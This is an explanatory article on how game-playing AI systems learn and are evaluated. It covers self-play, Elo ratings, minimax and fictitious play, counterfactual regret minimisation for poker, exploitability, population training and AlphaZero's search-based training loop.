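# How AI Systems Play Against Each Other: Self-Play, AI Competitions and Human-AI Teams

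## Games, ratings and the kinds of player

Game-playing AI consists of programs that play chess, Go, poker and similar games against people, against one another or as people's teammates. Researchers have built such programs since the 1950s. Games suit this research because the rules are fixed, the result is clear, and a program can easily play millions of rounds. In self-play, a program improves by playing copies of itself. In tournaments, finished programs play one another for points, which the organisers count. In human-AI teams, a person and a program choose moves together or play as partners.

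### Kinds of game

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines it as a game in which the players' payoffs add up to zero for every combination of strategies. Chess fits if a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Two-player poker fits too, since every chip one player wins comes from the other.

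In a fully cooperative game, all players share one reward. The card game Hanabi is a common example in AI research. Its players try to lay out each of five coloured suits in order from 1 to 5, and the group gets a single score.

Many games mix cooperation and competition. Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform that Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle launched in August 2025, has AI models play several of these games against each other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes its bargaining game, in which both players gain if they reach a deal and get nothing if they don't. Its word-association game sets one team of two against another, so play is cooperative within a team and zero-sum between teams. But Game Arena uses the same model for both members of a team, so a good result is weak evidence that the model would cooperate well with an unfamiliar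 partner.

Games also differ in what the players can see. A game has perfect information when players move one at a time and each knows the whole position and everything that led to it. Chess and Go meet this definition, but poker does not because each player holds private cards. Hanabi is unusual because players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own and depends on a limited supply of hints from partners.

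Hidden information changes what counts as a good move. A poker player who bets only with strong hands reveals their strength by betting, so betting with a weak hand is sometimes correct. Bluffing doesn't work in chess against an opponent who calculates correctly, because both players can see the whole board.

| Game | Payoffs | What a player can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, Go, checkers | Zero-sum, two players | Everything |
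| Two-player poker | Zero-sum | Own cards, shared cards and the betting |
| Diplomacy | Seven rivals who need temporary allies | The whole board, but not other players' private talks or pending orders |
| Hanabi | One shared score | Everyone's cards except one's own |
| Overcooked (a cooking video game) | One shared score | The whole kitchen, with both players acting at once |

Researchers know the result of perfect play for a few games. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw if neither side errs. Nobody has done this for chess, where exact tables cover only endgames with seven pieces or fewer. Chess and full-board Go therefore have no perfect player to compare a program with, so its strength can only be measured relative to other players.

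### How an engine and a language model choose a move

An engine is a program built to play one game or one family of games, such as Stockfish for chess or KataGo for Go. The mathematician Claude Shannon set out the classic method for chess in 1950, which combines search with evaluation. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, as far as time allows. An evaluation function, either a hand-written formula or a neural network, then gives each final position a number, such as +1 for an advantage worth about one pawn. Finally, the program works backwards from these numbers, assuming that each side picks its best move at every turn.

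Suppose move A wins a knight (+3) if the opponent overlooks a certain reply, but loses a pawn (−1) if the opponent finds it. Move B keeps half a pawn's advantage (+0.5) against every reply. The engine scores A at −1 and B at +0.5, and plays B.

Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second, as Kelly (2026) notes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. KataGo and other engines modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, examine far fewer. Their neural network estimates the chance of winning and suggests promising moves, and the search spends most of its time on those.

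A language model is a general-purpose AI trained on text. It writes its answer one small chunk at a time, predicting each chunk from all the text so far. To play chess, it reads a description of the position and writes a move, but nothing in this process guarantees that the move is legal. Newer models first write a long chain of reasoning, in which they can try variations in words, but this kind of search is much slower than a chess engine's.

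How well a language model plays depends partly on its harness, the software that connects it to the game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes its harness for chess. The model receives the current position as a line of code and the full list of moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and must return one move in standard notation. After an illegal move, the harness returns only a message that the move is invalid, and a model that fails four times in one turn loses the game. The harness in *LLM Chess* (2025) gives more help, because a model can request a picture of the board and all the legal moves before choosing one. A model that often loses track of the pieces would do much better under those rules without being any better at strategy.

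Illegal moves used to be a common problem when language models played chess. In 2023 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model built only to write text, played at roughly the level of a skilled human, while GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, could not finish a game without a few illegal moves. The Spectator still called the play "woeful" at Game Arena's first chess exhibition in August 2025, but by then most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification. Google announced the exhibition in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* and had no doubt that specialised engines would beat every leading language model.

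The distinction between the two kinds of player has since become a little less clear. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents Queen, a language model specially trained in chess. Over seven rounds of that training, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, more than 450 points above the best general-purpose model in the same test. It remained weaker than Leela, the engine its makers used as a benchmark.

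### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. At each step the learner observes the situation, takes an action and receives a reward. In a board game, the reward is usually zero until the end, when it depends on the result. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, often counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. Nobody has to tell the learner which moves were good, which is helpful because a single win or loss may come after a hundred moves of mixed quality.

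In self-play, a learner in a two-player game trains against current or earlier copies of itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a general scheme that covers most versions, in which the training run keeps a population of policies. Each round trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the population, adds it to the population, measures how all the policies perform against one another, and uses the results to decide how to draw opponents for the next round. The simplest version always uses the latest copy as the opponent.

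In self-play, a learner plays against a copy of itself. The opponent is always available and always about as strong as the learner, so the learner neither wins every game nor loses every game. It also needs no records of human play. In a cooperative game, the copy can act as a partner instead. In both cases, however, the learner practises only with players that resemble itself.

### Elo ratings

The Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, turns results into a number for each player. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected score per game is

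expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is about 0.56, and the expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. For a player 400 points ahead the exponent is −1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 91%. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

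An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. A 64% score could come from 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or from 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Strong chess players often draw with each other, so their results are closer to the second pattern.

Ratings are calculated from results in one of two ways. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, updates them as games come in, adding a constant times the difference between actual and expected score. For top players the constant is 10, so a 2700 player who meets a 2600 player gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 1.4 for a draw or 6.4 for a defeat. Game Arena instead finds the set of ratings that best fits all its results together. Both methods give each player a single number, so neither can represent non-transitive results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

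The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating in a pool of players changes none of the predictions, so the zero point is a convention. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set their weakest model to 0, which gave OpenAI's o3 a chess rating of 1009. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, reporting on the August 2025 exhibition, gave o3 an estimated human rating of 1686. Most of that difference probably comes from the choice of zero point.

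Aligning the zero points would not be enough to make ratings from different lists comparable, because a rating also depends on the opponents and the conditions of play. FIDE's ratings come from people playing people, and engine lists come from engines playing engines on standard hardware. Magnus Carlsen's highest FIDE rating is 2882. In August 2025, Chessdom noted in *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* that Stockfish had passed 3700. By the formula, Carlsen should score about one point in 112 games against Stockfish. That estimate may not be far off, but the two lists share no games that could confirm it.

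One remedy is to have players from different pools play each other. The website chessbenchllm plays language models against engines with known ratings on Lichess, an online chess server. It keeps those ratings fixed, so the models' ratings are on roughly the same scale as those of Lichess's human players. Its ranking, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 1963, compared with 1325 in Game Arena.

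The rating gap between two models can change from one list to another. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' chess ratings, Gemini 3 Pro leads Gemini 3 Flash by 28 points, which predicts a 54% score for Pro. On chessbenchllm's list, Pro leads by 97 points, which predicts 64%. The lists don't really contradict each other, because Flash's rating on the second rests on 27 games and could plausibly lie anywhere from 1662 to 2069, and the two models ran there at different reasoning settings. The choice of game matters even more. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest chess rating in Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' tests but finished eighth of ten at poker. Small differences on any of these lists deserve little weight, and calling one model stronger means little without specifying the game.

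### Three separate questions

Discussions of games and AI often run together three questions that need different evidence.

Only training experiments can show whether self-play makes a system strong, either by measuring a learner as self-play proceeds or by comparing it with a similar learner trained another way.

A tournament can show which system wins, regardless of how the entrants were developed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov using fast search on specialized hardware and an evaluation function that people had largely tuned by hand. Its victory was therefore not evidence for self-play, though it was a landmark for computer chess.

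Whether a human-AI team is an improvement depends on whether it is compared with the person or the AI alone. In an invented example, a person is rated 2500, an engine 3400 and the two together 3380, all in the same pool. The team is rated 880 points above the person but 20 below the engine. It shows augmentation because it outperforms the person alone, but not synergy, which requires outperforming its best member alone. The distinction matters most in freestyle chess, in which people can consult engines when choosing their moves, because almost anyone with a good engine can now beat a grandmaster.

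### Milestones

- **1959:** Arthur Samuel of IBM publishes his work on a checkers program that improves by playing against a copy of itself.
- **1997:** Deep Blue beats Kasparov in a six-game match.
- **2005:** Two amateurs using ordinary computers win a freestyle chess tournament that also includes grandmasters with engines.
- **2007:** Schaeffer and colleagues prove that checkers is a draw with perfect play.
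- **2016:** DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1.
- **2017:** AlphaZero learns chess through self-play, a step that PYMNTS's *Chess Learns to Live With Its Robot Overlords* (2026) counts as the start of a new phase.
- **2017:** Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beats top professionals at two-player no-limit poker.
- **2019:** Pluribus beats professionals at six-player poker, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reaches grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II.
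- **2022:** Meta's Cicero plays Diplomacy at a human level, negotiating with people in ordinary language.
- **August 2025:** o3 beats xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final of Game Arena's first chess exhibition for language models.
- **February 2026:** Game Arena adds poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion.
- **November 2026:** Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Game Arena's combined ranking of 39 language models, based on 147,015 matches in ten games.

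## What game theory says about learning by self-play

A learner in self-play plays only against itself, so it is not obvious why this should prepare it for other opponents. For two-player zero-sum games, a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1928 provides most of the answer.

### The minimax theorem

A table of payoffs can represent any finite two-player zero-sum game. The first player picks row i while the second picks column j, then the first wins a_ij and the second loses the same amount. For chess or poker, each row would be a complete plan for every situation that could arise, so the table would be too large to write out. Both players may randomise. If the first picks row i with probability x_i and the second picks column j with probability y_j, the first player wins Σ a_ij x_i y_j on average.

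Suppose the first player has to announce the probabilities x in advance. The second player then picks the column that hurts most, and the first is left with the smallest of the column averages. If the second player has to announce instead, the first picks the best row. Announcing first can't be an advantage. The minimax theorem states that, when both choose their probabilities well, it isn't a disadvantage either:

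max over x of (min over j of Σ_i a_ij x_i) = min over y of (max over i of Σ_j a_ij y_j) = v

The number v is the value of the game. A pair (x, y) that achieves it is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

A player who uses an equilibrium policy therefore averages at least v against every opponent, even one who knows the policy but not the outcomes of its random draws. In a symmetric game v is 0, so an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average to anyone. Chess and two-player poker become symmetric if the players swap seats after each game. An equilibrium policy depends only on the rules, so a learner can look for one without meeting its future opponents.

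This guarantees against losing, but it doesn't ensure a win against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against everybody, including somebody who always plays rock. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the equilibrium, and the most obvious kind of self-play can fail to find it.

### Rock-paper-scissors, step by step

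In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the first policy always plays rock, the best response to it, meaning the policy that scores highest against that one opponent, always plays paper. The best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. Each new policy beats the one before it by the largest possible margin, yet the fourth is identical to the first. A researcher who tested each policy only against its predecessor would see a win every time.

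In 1949, George Brown, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, proposed a remedy called fictitious play. Each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves, weighted by how often each occurred. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent has played rock R times, paper P times and scissors S times, rock would have earned S − P against those moves, paper R − S, and scissors P − R.

Suppose both players open with rock. From then on they make identical choices, so both face the same record of past moves. The best response to one rock is paper. Against one rock and one paper, paper earns 1 and scissors 0, so both play paper again. Against one rock and two papers, paper and scissors tie at 1, and players keep their current move when there is a tie. After the third paper, scissors earns 2 and paper 1, so both switch to scissors. They play scissors for six rounds, then rock for nine and paper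 for twelve, with each run three rounds longer than the last.

| Rounds so far | Rock, paper, scissors played | Shares | What a best response earns per round against these shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | 25%, 75%, 0% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1, 3, 6 | 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.30 |
| 31 | 10, 15, 6 | 32%, 48%, 19% | 0.16 |
| 85 | 28, 36, 21 | 33%, 42%, 25% | 0.09 |
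| 976 | 325, 351, 300 | 33%, 36%, 31% | 0.03 |

The shares of rock, paper and scissors approach one third each. The latest policy never improves, because it still plays only rock, only paper or only scissors. To benefit from fictitious play, a program has to use the average of its policies, for example by picking a past policy at random before each game.

In *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951), Julia Robinson proved that Brown's procedure converges to v in every finite two-player zero-sum game. At any point, the two players' records, averaged over the rounds played, give a lower and an upper bound on v, and Robinson showed that the gap between these bounds shrinks to zero as play continues.

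The error can shrink very slowly. In the table it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is always at least this fast. A 2014 counterexample depended on breaking ties in the worst possible way, so the conjecture could still have held under other tie-breaking rules. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with ten moves per player and no ties after the first step, in which the error falls no faster than one over the cube root of the number of rounds. There, a tenfold reduction takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) extends this to games where the exponent (1/2 for a square root, 1/3 for a cube root) is as close to zero as one likes.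 Robinson's theorem therefore guarantees convergence only in the long run, which can take far more rounds than any training budget allows.

### Regret, and the version used for poker

Poker has too many situations for anyone to write out its payoff table. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, which splits one enormous problem into many small ones.

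A player's regret for an action is how much more it would have scored by playing that action instead of the one it chose. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have scored 0, for a regret of 1, and scissors would have scored 1, for a regret of 2. The algorithm adds up these regrets over many rounds and plays each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals. After this round, it would play paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If no total is positive, it chooses at random.

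In poker the algorithm keeps a separate set of totals for every information set, which is a group of positions that look identical to the player. Everything the player can see is the same across the group, but the opponent's cards differ. For each information set I and action a, each round adds

(chance that the deal and the opponent's play lead to I) × (value of choosing a at I − value of the current policy at I)

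The first factor is the counterfactual part because it leaves out the player's own choices, as if the player had deliberately steered towards I. If the totals at some decision are −2 for folding, 3 for calling and 1 for raising, the next policy calls 75% of the time and raises 25%.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at each information set, so the algorithm can minimize regret at each one independently. Average regret falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. If both players' average regret is below some small ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating when both play their average policies. As in fictitious play, the guarantee applies only to the average policies, not the latest ones.

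Their test was two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. The full game has about 9 × 10^17 states, so they sorted similar hands into ten groups per betting round, which reduced the number to 1.65 × 10^12. Two billion rounds of self-play took just under 14 days on four processors. In the simplified game, an opponent using the best counter-strategy could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the resulting policy, compared with 750 thousandths from a player who always folds. They could not compute how much such an opponent could win in the full game.

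### Exploitability, and why a high rating can hide it

The figure of 2.2 is an exploitability. For a policy π in a two-player zero-sum game,

exploitability(π) = v − min over π′ of u(π, π′)

where u(π, π′) is what π earns on average against π′. The minimum comes from the best response to π, so exploitability is how much π loses, compared with equilibrium play, to the opponent best suited to beat it. For an equilibrium policy it is 0. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, since always playing paper wins half the games against it and loses a quarter.

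An Elo rating summarises a player's results against the opponents in the pool, while exploitability depends on the opponent best able to beat that player, and that opponent may never have entered the pool. In a rock-paper-scissors league with one player who always chooses rock and nine who always choose scissors, the rock player wins every game and tops the ratings. It also has the highest exploitability the game allows, because an opponent who always chose paper would beat it every time.

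In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) examined programs entered in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Most of the programs had used some form of counterfactual regret minimisation to approximate an equilibrium of a simplified game. Computing an exact best response to them was infeasible, so Lisý and Bowling built a crude approximation. It uses the opponent's own policy to track the probability of each of the opponent's 1,326 possible hands, then picks the most profitable bet on the assumption that neither side bets again. Because this is a legal strategy, its winnings are a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability.

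The top three poker programs in the 2016 competition finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand of each other. Lisý and Bowling tested the second and third, along with two older entrants, and found that each was exploitable for more than 3,180 thousandths per hand. A program that folded every hand would lose 750 thousandths per hand. The differences the competition measured were more than a hundred times smaller than the weaknesses it missed. Its ranking also didn't match the order of exploitability, because the third-placed program was the least exploitable of the four.

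They also tested a program that distinguished every possible hand but had planned for only a few bet sizes. A best response limited to those bet sizes could win just 90 thousandths per hand against it, but the crude method won about 2,400 when it could choose from 56 actions. Much of the program's weakness was in situations that its simplified training game had left out.

In larger games, researchers estimate an agent's exploitability by training an opponent to exploit it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) did this with search and reinforcement learning in *Approximate Exploitability*, and their method learned to exploit an AlphaZero agent. If the opponent fails, that is only weak evidence that the agent is hard to exploit, because a better-trained opponent might succeed.

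Even without cycles or hidden attackers, Elo can also rank two players in the wrong order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) describe a family of three-player examples in *On the Limitations of Elo*. If A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time, then A is favored against both opponents, but B collects more points overall and gets the higher rating.

### Cycles and the spinning top

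Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that ordinary self-play is based on the assumption that a policy that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a transitive game, where each policy has a strength f and the payoff between two policies v and w is f(v) − f(w). It also holds if, as in the Elo model, the chance of winning rises with that difference. In these games, self-play is better than training against a fixed opponent, because a learner that wins nearly every game gets almost no signal about how to improve. In a purely cyclic game, a policy's wins against some opponents are exactly offset by its losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

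Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the size of the cyclic part in games people actually play depends on the level of skill. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height stands for strength and width for the number of policies of similar strength that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone. It is wide in the middle because there are many styles at that level, each good against some and bad against others.

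They proved that the middle can be enormous. In Go, imagine that each player first fills its own half of the board. The order in which it places its stones can encode an identification number of about 1,000 bits. Once each player has read the other's number, both check a fixed table to see which of them should win, and the other resigns. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can contain a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies. These policies would lose badly to a competent opponent. The proof shows that long cycles exist, but not how often training runs into them.

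Their evidence for the overall shape is experimental. They sampled policies for nine games, mostly from search programs of varying depth, including some that tried to lose, and sorted them into layers. The top layer contains the policies used in an equilibrium of the whole sample. To find each next layer, they removed those policies and computed an equilibrium of the rest. The layers were widest in the middle. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycles were most common at middling ratings.

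Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide their troops among several battlefields, does not fit the pattern because its layers keep growing towards the top. Games that theorists invented to study often fit poorly. I am also cautious about the narrow tip in real games, since the samples cover only a tiny share of possible policies (the Go sample came from a 3×3 board). A policy near the tip may still lose to a weak opponent that specialises in beating it, as the later attack on KataGo showed.

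### Training against a varied population

If the picture is roughly right, it explains why a learner benefits from many different opponents. A policy that beats one member of a layer may only be a different style within the same layer. But Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a policy that beats every member of a complete layer must belong to a higher one. They tested this by repeatedly replacing the oldest policy in a population with the weakest one that could beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling between policies. Above a critical size, which varied from game to game, training reached the strongest policy in almost all the experiments. A learner that starts from human games or uses search should need fewer opponents, because it begins higher up the spinning top, where the layers are smaller.

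Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, turn this into a training method. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced PSRO in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, and it is an early form of the population scheme that Zhang and colleagues describe. Different rules for mixing opponents give different algorithms. Always using the latest policy gives repeated best response, and giving every past policy equal weight gives fictitious play. Using an equilibrium of the game among the existing policies gives an older method called double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starts with rock and adds paper. The equilibrium of those two is to play only paper, so it adds scissors next. The equilibrium of all three is to play each one third of the time. No response can beat that, so the method stops. Fictitious play was still 3 percentage points off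 after 976 rounds. But double oracle may have to add every policy in the game before it stops, as it does here, and real games have too many policies for that.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared several training methods on Colonel Blotto and a related game, allowing each the same number of training steps. Plain self-play did worst. The best method trained each useful policy only against opponents it already beat or tied with, to develop distinct specialists. Training a policy against the opponents that beat it made the population less varied, since rock trained against paper becomes more like scissors. Self-play slightly outperformed two of the three population methods on Blotto when they kept all the copies it had produced instead of only the last. So at least some of the benefit of population methods may come from keeping old policies. DeepMind's AlphaStar later used a league of past and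 specialised opponents.

Being hard to exploit and scoring highly against weak players are different goals, and these methods balance them differently. In a poker game with a six-card deck, Lanctot and colleagues found that PSRO won more from a set of fixed opponents, while a neural version of fictitious play eventually became less exploitable.

Newer results make it doubtful that neural networks need these methods. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed exact exploitability in five large games over more than 7,000 training runs. Deep-learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret did no better than generic policy gradients, which just make successful actions somewhat more likely. A plausible reason is that policy gradient methods usually take small steps and keep some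 randomness in the policy, so they don't switch abruptly from always playing rock to always playing paper. The cycling in the worked example is a real danger for learners that play exact best responses, but not every practical learner will behave that way.

### Where the guarantee stops

The minimax theorem applies only to games between two players with opposed interests. With a third player, an equilibrium policy can lose heavily, even in a zero-sum game. In one such game, three players each choose heads or tails, and the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, because anyone who switches alone loses 2, and the same is true of tails. If a learner settles on tails through self-play and then plays against two players who settled on heads, it loses 2 in every round. The other two don't have to be colluding, as they may simply have learned a different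 habit. Choosing heads or tails with equal probability would cut the learner's average loss to 1, and no policy can guarantee a smaller one. Pluribus therefore succeeded at six-player poker without the guarantee that the minimax theorem provides in two-player zero-sum games.

Finding an equilibrium also becomes harder once a game has more than two players or is no longer zero-sum. Bertrand and colleagues note that the problem then falls into a class that computer scientists consider intractable. Fictitious play may never converge in games of mixed interests. It does converge when all players share one reward, according to the survey of earlier results in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025), but convergence is not enough in those games.

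Take two partners who each choose A or B. If they match, both get 1, and if they don't, both get 0. There are two good equilibria, both choosing A and both choosing B, and nothing in the rules favours either. Self-play will typically settle on one of them by chance. Now run the training many times, so that half the runs produce A-players and half produce B-players:

| | Partner learned A | Partner learned B |
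| --- | --- | --- |
| **Learner chose A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Learner chose B** | 0 | 1 |

Every pair that trained together scores 1. Partners from independent runs choose the same convention half the time, so they average 0.5. With ten equally likely conventions instead of two, they would average 0.1. If there are two conventions but something in the training leads 90% of runs to settle on A, the average across runs is 0.82. A person who prefers B would still score 0 with most of those learners.

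No test within a single training run can reveal this. Both partners score the maximum and neither could gain by changing alone, so their distance from equilibrium is zero by the usual measure. More self-play won't help, because the learner has nothing left to improve against its own copy. Practice with partners of both kinds could help if the game lasts several rounds. A learner could then copy its partner's last move and match it from the second round on, as long as the partner sticks to its convention.

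Lanctot and colleagues measured the effect in a video game of laser tag, where a player earns a point for tagging the other and the tagged player loses none. They trained several pairs of learners, changing only the random seed, and then mixed the pairs. On the smallest map, the two players' combined score fell from 30.4 with the original partner to 20.0 with a partner from another run, a loss of 34%. On the largest map the loss was 72%. A parallel version of PSRO reduced these losses to about 5% and 15%. In a similar game where the players only gathered apples and had little need to coordinate, they did almost exactly as well with partners from other runs as with their own. Compatible habits matter much more in Hanabi and Overcooked, where the players share a single score.

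## Training experiments in board, card and video games

The convergence theorems for self-play apply to players that compute exact best responses or regrets. A neural network learning chess does neither, so researchers have to test by experiment whether it becomes strong by playing itself. The first clearly positive result came from backgammon in the early 1990s.

### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program that learned by playing both sides of its own games. After each roll of the dice, it scored every legal move with a small neural network and played the one with the best expected outcome. Training moved each estimate slightly towards the next one. For example, if the network gave White a 60% chance of winning and then 50% one move later, training lowered the first estimate slightly. It moved the last estimate of the game towards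 the actual result. Over many games, information about winning and losing spread backwards from the final positions towards the opening.

TD-Gammon's earliest training games were random and could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the positions of the checkers played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games. The stronger versions that played champions also received Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, which encoded expert concepts.

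TD-Gammon played only short matches against people. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. One backgammon game can be worth several points, so 40 games could not show whether Robertie or the program was stronger. The program's effect on expert play is better evidence of its strength. For 30 years, experts had played a risky move called slotting on certain opening rolls. After TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, slotting almost disappeared from tournaments.

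Tesauro thought the dice were part of the explanation, because they forced the program into a wide variety of positions. In a game without chance, a learner might see only a narrow set of positions and settle on a poor strategy that works well enough against itself. Researchers had already run into this problem in checkers and Go.

### The AlphaZero loop

DeepMind found a method that worked in Go without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Later that year Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to other games and called it AlphaZero. Both programs repeat the same steps:

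1. A neural network takes in the position and produces a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of the final result.
2. A tree search uses the network to explore what might follow, and produces improved move probabilities π.
3. The program draws a move from π, plays it, and continues in the same way for both sides until the game ends with a result z.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
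5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The search in step 2 consists of many simulations, 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero and 800 in AlphaZero's training. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score, where

score = average value so far + c × p × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes the result in the average value of every move that led there. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried. This term shrinks as visits accumulate, so the choice of move gradually depends more on the average value.

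Here is an invented position after 80 simulations, with values on a scale from 0 (a loss) to 1 (a win) and c = 1.25:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 60 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.20 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

The next simulation follows B. If the averages stay the same, B will end with about 630 of the 800 visits and A with about 150. The probabilities π are the shares of visits, so the training target for B is 79%, up from the network's initial 20%.

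Step 4 minimises the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

summed over all moves, plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first part is smallest when the value matches the result of the game, and the second when the network's probabilities match the search's.

### Why search makes a better teacher

AlphaZero's network improves by learning to copy a stronger player, which is the same network combined with search. Copying the moves it would choose without search would not improve it. The network alone judges a position in one pass, while the search combines its judgements of hundreds of later positions. Some of these are close to the end of the game, and when the search reaches a finished game, it uses the exact result under the rules. The network's errors are partly independent from one position to the next, so averaging over many positions cancels some of them.

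Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero's final network an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the network with search. As training brings the network closer to its search results, the next search starts from better proposals and becomes stronger.

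Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) later tested the value of search more directly in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. They trained two versions of a program on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with the same network size and amount of training. The version that used a standard method without search learned more slowly than the one that learned from search results, and ended with a much lower score. The experiment used only one single-player game, but the result supports the explanation.

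AlphaZero also needs a source of randomness to replace backgammon's dice. During training, it adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, and it doesn't always play the move that the search visited most. This produces a wider range of positions, but the opponent is still a copy of AlphaZero. If the network badly misjudges a kind of position that neither side ever aims for, self-play may not correct the mistake. Attackers later found such positions in Go.

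### Results in Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, whereas AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, had started by imitating human experts. In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days and overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. It then beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match, using 4 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to AlphaGo Lee's 48. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games, and produced a program that beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used almost the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and hand-designed inputs.

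Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human players' moves. This network played better at first, but the self-taught program surpassed it within 24 hours, despite remaining worse at predicting professional moves. Training a network to predict human moves doesn't reward it for finding moves that people overlook. This comparison is better evidence for self-play than the 100–0 match against AlphaGo Lee, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design, and changes to the design alone added more than 1,000 rating points.

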